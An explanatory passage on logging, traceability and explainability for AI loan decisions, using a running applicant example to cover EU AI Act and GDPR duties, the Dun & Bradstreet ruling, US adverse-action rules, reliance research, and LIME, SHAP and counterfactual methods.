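| Requirements matrix | Each requirement, the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it | Whether anyone tested how the points table treats missed payments |
| Data provenance | Training data and its sources | Which past loans led to the 20 points that one missed payment costs |
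| Version history | Successive versions of the model and the changes between them | Which points table was in use on the day she applied |
| Output record | One input, one model version and one output | That she scored 50 |

Safety guidelines for aircraft and car software prescribe links like those in a requirements matrix. The lender could use such a matrix to find the flaw in its points table, where an applicant with exactly five years in a job fits two rows. The requirement "every applicant gets exactly one score" needs a test at each boundary, and an empty cell in the matrix would show that a test is missing. Such links also help people change the software later. In a 2015 experiment by Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed, 71 people changed source code 24% faster with the links than without them, and their solutions were 50% more correct.

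Good records of one kind don't make up for missing records of another. The lender might be able to show exactly what its predictor returned for Ana without knowing that a broker had entered the wrong job dates for 400 of the loans in the training data.

### Replaying a decision without explaining it

Suppose a lender using the opaque predictor refused Ana a loan. The log contains her 300 input values, the versions of the model and its software, and the predicted 9.1% risk of default. An investigator loads the archived model, enters the 300 values and gets 9.1% again. The lender approves only applicants below 8%, so the refusal followed from the model's result, and nobody altered that result afterwards.

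The investigator still doesn't know why the risk was 9.1%. A more detailed log could also record the path that Ana's application took through each of the 800 trees. That would document the computation completely, but neither Ana nor the investigator could work out the reason from 800 paths.

Replay does let the investigator experiment by changing Ana's one missed payment to none, leaving the other inputs alone and running the model again. If the risk drops to 7.4%, the missed payment made the difference between refusal and approval. This partly explains the decision, but the explanation comes from the experiment, not the log. A lender can also have the opposite problem, where a loan officer tells Ana clearly that her debts are too high but no record shows whether that was the real reason.

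### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act splits these records between technical documentation and logs. Under Article 11, providers of high-risk systems must write the documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Article 11* page adds that smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and assessors must accept.

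The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what a system's technical documentation must contain, including the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and changes over the system's lifetime. The provider must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and describe any pre-trained systems from other companies and how it used or modified them. Datasheets must cover where the training data came from and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned, but only "where relevant". It is unclear what this means for a lender that rents a model and has never seen its training data. The AI Act separately requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give such customers information about the model, but not the data itself.

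*Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the legal text, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) need for monitoring. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

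Credit scoring has no such list. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* page notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A lender that logs errors, changes in performance and overrides by staff could therefore argue that it complies, even if it doesn't keep enough data to replay the decision to refuse Ana.

Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. They must keep logs for at least six months under Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and deployers have the same minimum under Article 26, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a lender doesn't have to keep the logs its model supplier records on the supplier's own servers. Financial institutions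 subject to EU internal governance rules keep their logs with the records that financial services law requires, which may mean a longer period.

A lender outside those rules might delete Ana's log after six months and have only the documentation of the system that refused her when she complains. But the retention period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose". Six months is hard to defend for a system that predicts defaults over two years, because the lender would delete the predictions before it could compare them with what happened.

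### The logging standards

Two draft standards would supply more detail. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). According to its cover, voting on the draft ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. The European one is prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, which CEN and CENELEC sent to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. It links its general logging requirements to levels of traceability and has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

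According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard contains the technical foundations and the European standard connects them to the AI Act, so providers that follow the European standard could benefit from the presumption of conformity. The international standard had reached its final draft by June 2026. In July, Luxembourg's official overview, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed both standards as under development.

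VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association, summarises the international draft, under which systems would log events in normal operation, during automated monitoring and when people intervene. Entries would include error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks, times and component identifiers. The draft offers a sample data structure but doesn't impose a format, so two lenders could both follow the standard and keep logs that an auditor would have to convert before comparing.

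### What a useful log holds

Bisconti and Galisai propose a set of fields that is better suited to reconstructing a single decision. Applied to the lender's agent, it would look like this:

| Field | Entry for Ana's application |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Form, bank statements and covering letter |
| Outputs | The refusal and the text of the letter |
| Confidence or calibration information | The agent's stated confidence and how often such statements have proved right |
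| Model identity and version | The supplier's exact version name |
| Data sources used for the decision | Her credit register entry as it read at that moment |
| Tool calls and external actions | The query to the register, the reply and the sending of the letter |

They also call for synchronised clocks, records of who did what, and a way to detect tampering. Synchronisation matters because a bank may correct Ana's register entry on the day she applies. If the lender's and the register's clocks differ by ten minutes, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent read the entry before or after the correction.

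Bisconti and Galisai want an agent's log to show which tools it used, in what order, and with what parameters and results. Suppose the agent queries the register with a mistyped date of birth and receives the record of another woman called Ana, who missed two payments. The refusal letter would look normal and the register's reply would be correct for the query, so only the logged parameters would reveal the mistake.

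The agent's behaviour also depends on its available tools, its memory and the policies that bind it, all of which can change between applications. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, want providers to save versioned snapshots of all three. An agent that keeps notes on past applicants could become stricter over several months without anyone updating it. Nannini and colleagues argue that without the snapshots a provider can't distinguish this drift from random variation.

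Repeated tests can often detect drift, so that claim goes a little too far. If the agent approved Ana's application in 70 of 100 runs in January and in 40 of 100 in June, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the test wouldn't show whether the agent's memory, a new tool or a changed model caused the drop, so the lender needs the snapshots to find the cause.

Nannini and colleagues also want a record of human oversight that covers what the agent proposed, whom the system notified, and what that person decided and why. Such a record would show, for example, that a loan officer had confirmed 200 refusals at four seconds each. They conclude that, as the law stands, high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced can't meet the AI Act's requirements. They wrote in April 2026, before legislators postponed the duties, so for credit scoring the conclusion now matters from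 December 2027. The reasoning still holds, because a provider can't show that an earlier assessment still applies to its agent without knowing whether the agent has changed.

### Datasheets, model cards and hashes

Datasheets and model cards have become common ways to document data and models. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer a fixed list of questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what others should or shouldn't use it for. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A model card describes a model's intended uses and its performance, including for different groups of people.

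Both depend on what their writers know and choose to disclose. Bisconti and Galisai point out that some providers rely on open data with incomplete documentation. The lender can describe its own past loans in detail, but it may know little about how a credit register corrects errors. A model card can also become outdated when someone retrains the model without updating the card.

A content hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, can show whether an archived file is the one the lender used. Changing even one number in the points table produces a different hash. The lender stores the table's hash with each decision, and an investigator later computes the hash of the archived table and checks that the two match. The same method works for training data and program code. A common run identifier can then link the data, code and settings behind a model, so that engineers can repeat the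 training process.

Hashes can also protect the log. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes Ana's score from 50 to 45, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes. To guard against this, the lender can regularly send the latest hash to an outside auditor.

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, not that their data is correct, and a hash is useless if nobody kept the file. The lender can't compute a hash for a rented model because it never has the file. It can pin the version, so that its software always requests one exact version instead of the latest, but it must trust the supplier not to change the model supplied under that version name. Pinning also stops working once the supplier withdraws the version.

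### Tracing an output back to training data

Even perfect provenance records show only which data went into a model. Training-data attribution tries to determine which of that data influenced a particular output. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Repeating this for each of 50,000 past loans would take 50,000 rounds of training.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017. If a model with parameters θ was fitted to n examples, removing example z changes an output f by approximately

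Δf ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) measures how sensitive the loss on example z is to changes in the parameters. H measures the curvature of the loss over all the data, which limits how far a single example can shift the parameters. ∇f(θ) measures how much the output changes when the parameters change.

This works in a very simple model. Suppose the lender's model has only one parameter, θ, which is the average default rate in 1,000 loans. If 60 of them defaulted, θ = 0.06. With the usual squared error, L = ½(x − θ)², where x is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Then H = 1 and, for a loan that defaulted, ∇L = 0.06 − 1 = −0.94. The output is θ, so ∇f = 1. The formula predicts that removing this loan lowers the rate by 0.94/1,000, or 0.094 percentage points. The rate actually falls to 59/999, a drop of 0.0941 points.

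The estimate is much less dependable for large neural networks. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it when there are billions of parameters. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a stable minimum, which is often untrue of such networks, and the estimates can differ considerably from the results of retraining. The basic formula doesn't fit the lender's 800 trees either, because a tree's output changes in jumps and has no useful derivative. The lender can instead retrain the trees without a whole group of loans, such as those from the careless broker, and compare Ana's new result with the original.

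OLMoTrace, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI presented in 2025, searches the trillions of tokens of training text instead. It finds passages in a response from one of the institute's OLMo language models that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the long and unusual ones, and within seconds shows the documents that contain them.

A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that it caused the response. The search also misses documents that express the same idea in other words, and it needs access to the complete training data, which most suppliers don't provide. Even with access, the search would help Ana little, because a phrase such as "we regret to inform you" might match thousands of documents, none of which would show why the agent refused her.

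### How complete the records are in practice

Public documentation of large models is patchy and has recently got worse by one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the 2025 edition added questions and companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that any one company became more secretive. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, so the information available to a lender depends heavily on which supplier it chooses.

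Provenance also gets lost as data passes from one organisation to the next. In a 2025 paper, Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited nearly 4,000 public text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use. A developer who checked only the dataset's licence would miss most of these restrictions.

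Companies that use AI have a simpler problem. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. It gives no figures.

### Ana's application a year later

How much the lender can recover after a year depends on the design as well as on its records:

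| Design | What the lender must have kept | What it can recover | What it may not recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | The rules then in force, Ana's three facts | The approval, recomputed on paper | Why the debt limit is 40% |
| Points score | The points table, Ana's three facts | Her 50 points, five short of approval | Why a missed payment costs 20 points, if the training data is gone |
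| Opaque predictor | The model, its software, Ana's 300 inputs | The 9.1% risk, by replay | A reason that a person can follow |
| Agent on a withdrawn model | All texts, tool calls and replies | What the agent read, did and wrote | Whether it would have decided the same way again |

For the predictor, the lender has to save the 300 values as they were that day. It can't recreate them by querying the credit register again, because the register may have changed. If it saves only the bank statements, it must also keep the version of the program that turned them into spending patterns. The values need little storage, about 240 megabytes a year for 100,000 applications at eight bytes per value.

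The agent is the hardest case because the lender can't archive the model. If the agent refused Ana in its only run, nobody can now find out that it would have approved her in seven runs out of ten. Running her application on the supplier's new model would only show what the new model does. An investigator can still compare the letter with the logged register entry and check the arithmetic. This might uncover a factual error, but it wouldn't show that the refusal was partly due to chance.

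The lender can reduce this problem in advance. It could run every application several times and log all the results, or archive an open model and run it with software that makes the output repeatable. It could also limit the agent to extracting the three facts from Ana's documents and base the decision on the points score. If the supplier later withdraws the model, a loan officer can still check the facts against the documents and add up the points.

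### Detailed logs and privacy

A log detailed enough to replay the agent's decision contains Ana's bank statements, which may reveal her illnesses, her religion and whom she lives with. Keeping them creates another copy that someone could steal or misuse. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Under the AI Act, data protection law can override the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

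An agent's memory raises the same conflict. The Spanish data protection authority published guidance on agents on 18 February 2026. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, organisations must separate memory by user and purpose, limit how long they keep it, and be able to erase a person's data. But if the lender erases Ana's data from a memory snapshot, it can no longer exactly replay other decisions the agent made using that memory.

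Storing hashes instead of the data doesn't resolve the conflict. The points score distinguishes only 27 combinations, so anyone could compute the hash of each and see which matches Ana's. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but the lender can't turn a hash back into the values it would need for a replay.

Erasure also conflicts with a log that nobody can alter. One solution is to encrypt each applicant's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. The entries and their chain of hashes stay intact, but nobody can read Ana's data. The lender would still have to convince the data protection authority that this counts as erasure.

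Simpler designs need less personal data. With the points score, the lender can delete Ana's bank statements once the time for disputing the facts has passed, keep three values, and still show how she got 50 points. With the agent, deleting the statements would remove the evidence an investigator needs to check whether the agent read them correctly.

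## Explainability: what must be explained, and to whom

A lender that keeps Ana's three values can show an auditor how she got 50 points. Ana may instead want to know whether it's worth applying again in the spring. An explanation has to suit the person who receives it, which distinguishes explainability from three properties that people often confuse with it.

### Interpretability, transparency and justification

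Interpretability is a property of the model, so the points score is interpretable no matter who asks about it. Transparency means disclosing facts about the system, such as that the lender uses AI, which data the system uses and how often it is wrong. Justification means showing that the decision was right.

Suppose the lender publishes a formula with a million terms, each multiplying one fact about the applicant by a weight. The lender has been transparent, but nobody can follow the whole sum. Whether the lender can explain a refusal depends on the applicant, even though the model is the same for everyone. For Ana, three terms might account for nearly all of the gap between her score and the pass mark, so a letter naming those three would be short and accurate. For someone else, the gap might come from 40,000 terms that each contribute a little, and no short letter could describe it accurately.

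A bad rule can be easy to explain. A lender that refuses everyone who applies on a Monday can explain each refusal perfectly, and applicants know exactly what to do differently. The explanation does at least let people object to the rule. Conversely, the opaque predictor may be right that Carla would default, although nobody can tell her why it put her risk at 11.5%.

An explanation can also be true but useless. If the lender writes that Ana scored 50 and needed 55, she still doesn't know which fact counted against her. The explanation she needs depends on what she wants to do. To apply again, she needs a reason she can change. To correct an error, she needs the facts that the lender relied on. To contest the decision, she may be able to use even a reason she can't change. A letter that gives her age as the reason, for example, could help her lawyer. Carla can't use a letter for any of these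 purposes if her screen reader can't read it.

### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose the lender uses the points score. Ana got 20 points for her debts, 15 for her one missed payment and 15 for her three years in the job. She missed the payment 20 months ago. Four people might ask why the lender refused her:

| Who asks | What they have to decide | An explanation they could use |
|---|---|---|
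| Ana | Whether to reapply, correct a fact or complain | The missed payment cost her 20 points and she was 5 short. In just over four months it will be more than two years old, and if nothing else changes she will score 70. |
| Loan officer | Whether to override the score | Ana was 5 points short. The score treats a payment missed by two days like one missed by three months, and it doesn't read covering letters. |
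| Auditor | Whether the lender applies a lawful policy consistently | The table in force that day gives 50 points for these values, everyone with the same values got the same answer, and these are the refusal rates by age and sex. |
| Developer | Whether to change the model | One missed payment earns 15 points and not 20 because of loans from a single broker. At 20 points, Ana would have passed. |

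All four explanations are true, but they aren't interchangeable. Refusal rates by age wouldn't help Ana decide when to reapply, and an auditor couldn't tell from her letter whether the lender treats similar people alike.

Even when explaining Ana's own result, the lender can choose which changes to mention. She would also have passed, with 60 points, if her debt payments had been below 500 euros a month or if she had been in her job for five years. If the lender told her only to stay in her job for another two years, that would be true, but she would wait about 20 months longer than she needed to.

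Because the model is opaque, the lender has to produce these explanations with a separate method after training and then check that they match what the model computed.

### The AI Act and the GDPR

Article 13 of the AI Act covers what must be explained to those who use a system, such as a loan officer. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (RGPD, *Article 13*). The instructions for use must be concise, complete, correct and clear. Because the article requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" rather than an interpretable model, the provider of an opaque predictor can argue that good instructions and a chart of the main factors are enough.

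Article 86 gives Ana her own right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the decision, so the lender can't avoid the duty by having an officer sign each refusal. A manual written for Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs points out that the article leaves open how to comply.

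Ana probably couldn't use this right for a loan before 2 December 2027. Under the amended dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until then, although the chapter containing Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

The Act may not cover the three hand-written rules. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, according to the text accompanying *Recital 72* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and three fixed conditions hardly do that. Carla, who is refused under the rules, would then have to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which covers automated decisions whatever the technology.

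Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. For years, scholars disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) reads the GDPR as granting a right to information but no substantive right to a detailed explanation. The EU's highest court has since interpreted the right more broadly.

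### Why handing over the algorithm is not enough

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing.

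CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency challenged the order, but an Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency hadn't explained the result. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered that the agency had done enough. CK then went to court herself, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert asked for her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

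In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency had to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

The judges reasoned from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons. A formula that CK couldn't follow wouldn't help her understand them. The judges added that complexity doesn't release a company from the duty to explain. For a credit profile, they suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

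Neither publishing the million-term formula nor printing Ana's path through all 800 trees meets this standard. The points table would probably pass if the lender added her three values and a few plain sentences, because a short table isn't a complex formula. For the predictor, the lender could write that, without the missed payment, her estimated risk would have been 7.4%, below the 8% limit.

However, with 300 inputs, many different changes could reverse a refusal, and the suggested form of explanation lets the lender report the least embarrassing one. Ana can't check from her letter whether the lender left out a more important factor. CK had the same difficulty, since she was refused even though the score she received favoured approval.

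The judgment deals with part of this problem. A national law can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets, as Austria's did. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can then compare the explanation with the actual computation, if the company kept the model and the inputs.

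The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this category broadly, holding in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score counts as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A proposal to amend the GDPR is pending. At the start of July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that disagreement over the proposal's content had delayed a vote.

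### Reasons for refusal in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, quotes the rule in *Circular 2023-03* (2023). The reasons must be specific, include the principal ones, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

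Regulation B requires less than the European judgment. Its official commentary allows a lender to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

Even with a simple score, the lender has to choose a method for finding the principal reason. The commentary accepts at least two. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average of people who only just passed, or with the average of all applicants. With invented averages, Ana's refusal would look like this:

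| Factor | Ana | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 20 | 28 | 21 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 12 | 28 |
| Time in job | 15 | 19 | 17 |

Ana falls furthest behind on debt payments (8 points) when compared with applicants who just passed, but on missed payments (13 points) when compared with all applicants. Two honest lenders using the same table could therefore send her different principal reasons. An accurate account of the factors scored doesn't show which mattered most, because that depends on whom she is compared with.

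On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars, from 2022 and 2023, on how all this applies to AI (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The Act and the regulation stayed in place. The 2022 circular had warned that a creditor couldn't excuse itself because its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that on 5 May 2026 the agency issued a new circular, 2026-03, with much the same warning. The number and content he gives are so close to those of the withdrawn circular 2022-03 that he may have confused the two.

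Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendment removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special-purpose credit programs. The first change reduces what an auditor has to look for under this rule, but none of the three changes what a lender must tell Ana.

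If a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. Ana could then ask that company to correct a mistaken entry. It is disputed whether federal supervisors will look closely at the reasons lenders give. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Better Markets complained in November 2026 about a new AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group said the framework fails to address the fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

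*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct errors. The state's implementing rules extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). If the bank used the opaque predictor, it would have to show Ana 300 values. She might spot a wrong date among them, but she couldn't tell which values led to the refusal. The federal duty to give principal reasons fills some of that gap.

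### Do explanations help people decide better?

Article 13 rests on the idea that an operator who can interpret an output will use it appropriately. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly by giving people predictions with and without explanations and counting how often they follow the predictions.

Following a system more often isn't the same as following it at the right times. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 of the agent's recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The officer decides correctly by following a right one or overriding a wrong one:

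| | Right ones followed, of 80 | Wrong ones followed, of 20 | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 66 | 16 | 82 | 70 |
| Useful explanation | 66 | 6 | 72 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation increases the officer's trust without improving decisions. The useful one hardly changes how often the officer follows the agent, but it helps the officer doubt the agent in the right cases. Even then, the officer only matches the 80 correct decisions the lender would get by always following the agent. A survey of how much officers trust the agent could easily make the persuasive explanation look better.

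An early set of large experiments found no such improvement, even with models simple enough to understand. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomised, pre-registered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers varied how many features the model used and whether participants could see its workings, but kept its predictions the same. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

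Later reviews agree that explanations add little on average. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people did better with an AI that explained its predictions than with no AI, but no better than with the predictions alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

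Language models can write fluent, persuasive reasons for almost any answer. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations led people to rely more on a model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources they could check or when its explanation contradicted itself.

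*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model didn't make people's decisions more accurate on average, or their confidence better calibrated. People relied more on the predictions being explained, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made response times longer and more variable. A lender that adds well-written reasons to its agent's recommendations could therefore pay for more of its officers' time without reducing the number of wrong decisions.

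Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much they could earn by being right. In a loan file, an officer can verify a missed payment in seconds if the explanation cites the line of the bank statement that shows it. A paragraph about the applicant's general financial discipline takes much longer to check, and the officer may just believe it.

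How an organisation presents AI advice also matters. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made participants think before accepting the AI's advice, for instance by having them decide for themselves first. This reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support, and that tests should measure both how confident people feel and how well they recover from the AI's errors.

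Nearly all of these experiments put people in the position of the loan officer. Ana doesn't have to decide whether to follow the score, so the results are weak evidence about whether an explanation would help her challenge it. To test that, the lender could give 100 volunteers a fictional applicant's file and a refusal letter that relies on one wrong fact, such as a payment recorded as missed that the applicant had made on time. It could then count how many volunteers find the error and ask for a correction.

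## Explaining an opaque model after it has been trained

A lender that uses an opaque model has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. That explanation can misstate why the model refused an applicant, even when the model's prediction about the applicant was correct. A refusal letter can therefore give the wrong reason even if it is clear enough for volunteers to spot a wrong fact in it.

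The best-known methods don't examine all 800 trees. They change the inputs, run the predictor again and summarise how the output responds.

### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain Ana's 9.1% risk, the software creates several thousand variants of her application by changing some of her 300 inputs at random. It runs each variant through the predictor and records the risk. It then gives each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from Ana's real application. Finally, it fits a short linear formula, using perhaps five inputs, that minimises

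Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the predictor's risk for variant z, g(z) is the short formula's estimate, and π(z) is the weight. The inputs with the largest coefficients in g become the explanation. The method is fast. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

The result depends on how quickly the weights shrink as variants get further from Ana's case. Suppose the predicted risk hardly changes while debt payments take between 25% and 34% of income, but jumps at 35%. Ana's payments take 30%, so debt gets a coefficient near zero if only very close variants count, and a large one if more distant variants count too. Both formulas describe the predictor correctly over their own range, but the reasons in Ana's letter would differ depending on which was used.

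LIME also generates the variants randomly, so a second run can produce a different formula. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users of LIME shouldn't overlook. If the predictor's output curves sharply even close to Ana's application, no straight-line formula fits it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how well the formula fits the variants and showing the user the result.

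### SHAP: averaging over every order

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a prediction among the model's inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the inputs one at a time, crediting each with the change it causes. Because that change can depend on which inputs have already been revealed, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

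Take an applicant whose predicted default risk is 0.20 with neither feature known, 0.50 with only debt known, 0.30 with only income known and 0.80 with both:

| Order | Debt adds | Income adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then income | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Income, then debt | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Debt gets 0.40 and income 0.20. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.80. For any number of features, the credit for feature i is

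φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With 300 features there are 2^300 possible sets of known features, so the software estimates the sum from a sample or uses a faster method designed for the type of model, such as the one for decision trees.

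Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way to divide credit for a prediction among a model's features that has three properties. The credits add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution. The model can't run with a blank input, and the proof doesn't settle how to represent a feature as unknown.

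One option is to fill in the unknown features with values from other applicants, ignoring how features are related. The software then runs the model on people who don't exist, such as someone with a monthly income of 1,900 euros who pays the tax due on 6,000. Another option is to average only over people who resemble the applicant in the known features. This can attribute part of the prediction to an input the model doesn't use. Suppose a model uses only income and predicts a 10% risk for an applicant, against an average of 6%. A second input, tax paid, follows exactly from income. Revealing either input first raises the expected risk by four percentage points, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each input is assigned two points, so a letter to the applicant could name tax as a reason although the model ignores it.

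### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They argue that such explanations help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without anyone having to describe the model's internal logic.

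To find one, the software searches for an altered application x′ that gets the desired output y′ and stays close to the real application x. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where λ sets how strictly the output must match. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance d by dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. Suppose Ana's risk would fall below 8% if her debt payments dropped from 30% to 26% of her income, or if she had been in her job for six years instead of three. If the typical spread is 8 percentage points for debt and 4 years for time in job, the distances are 0.5 and 0.75, and the method reports the debts.

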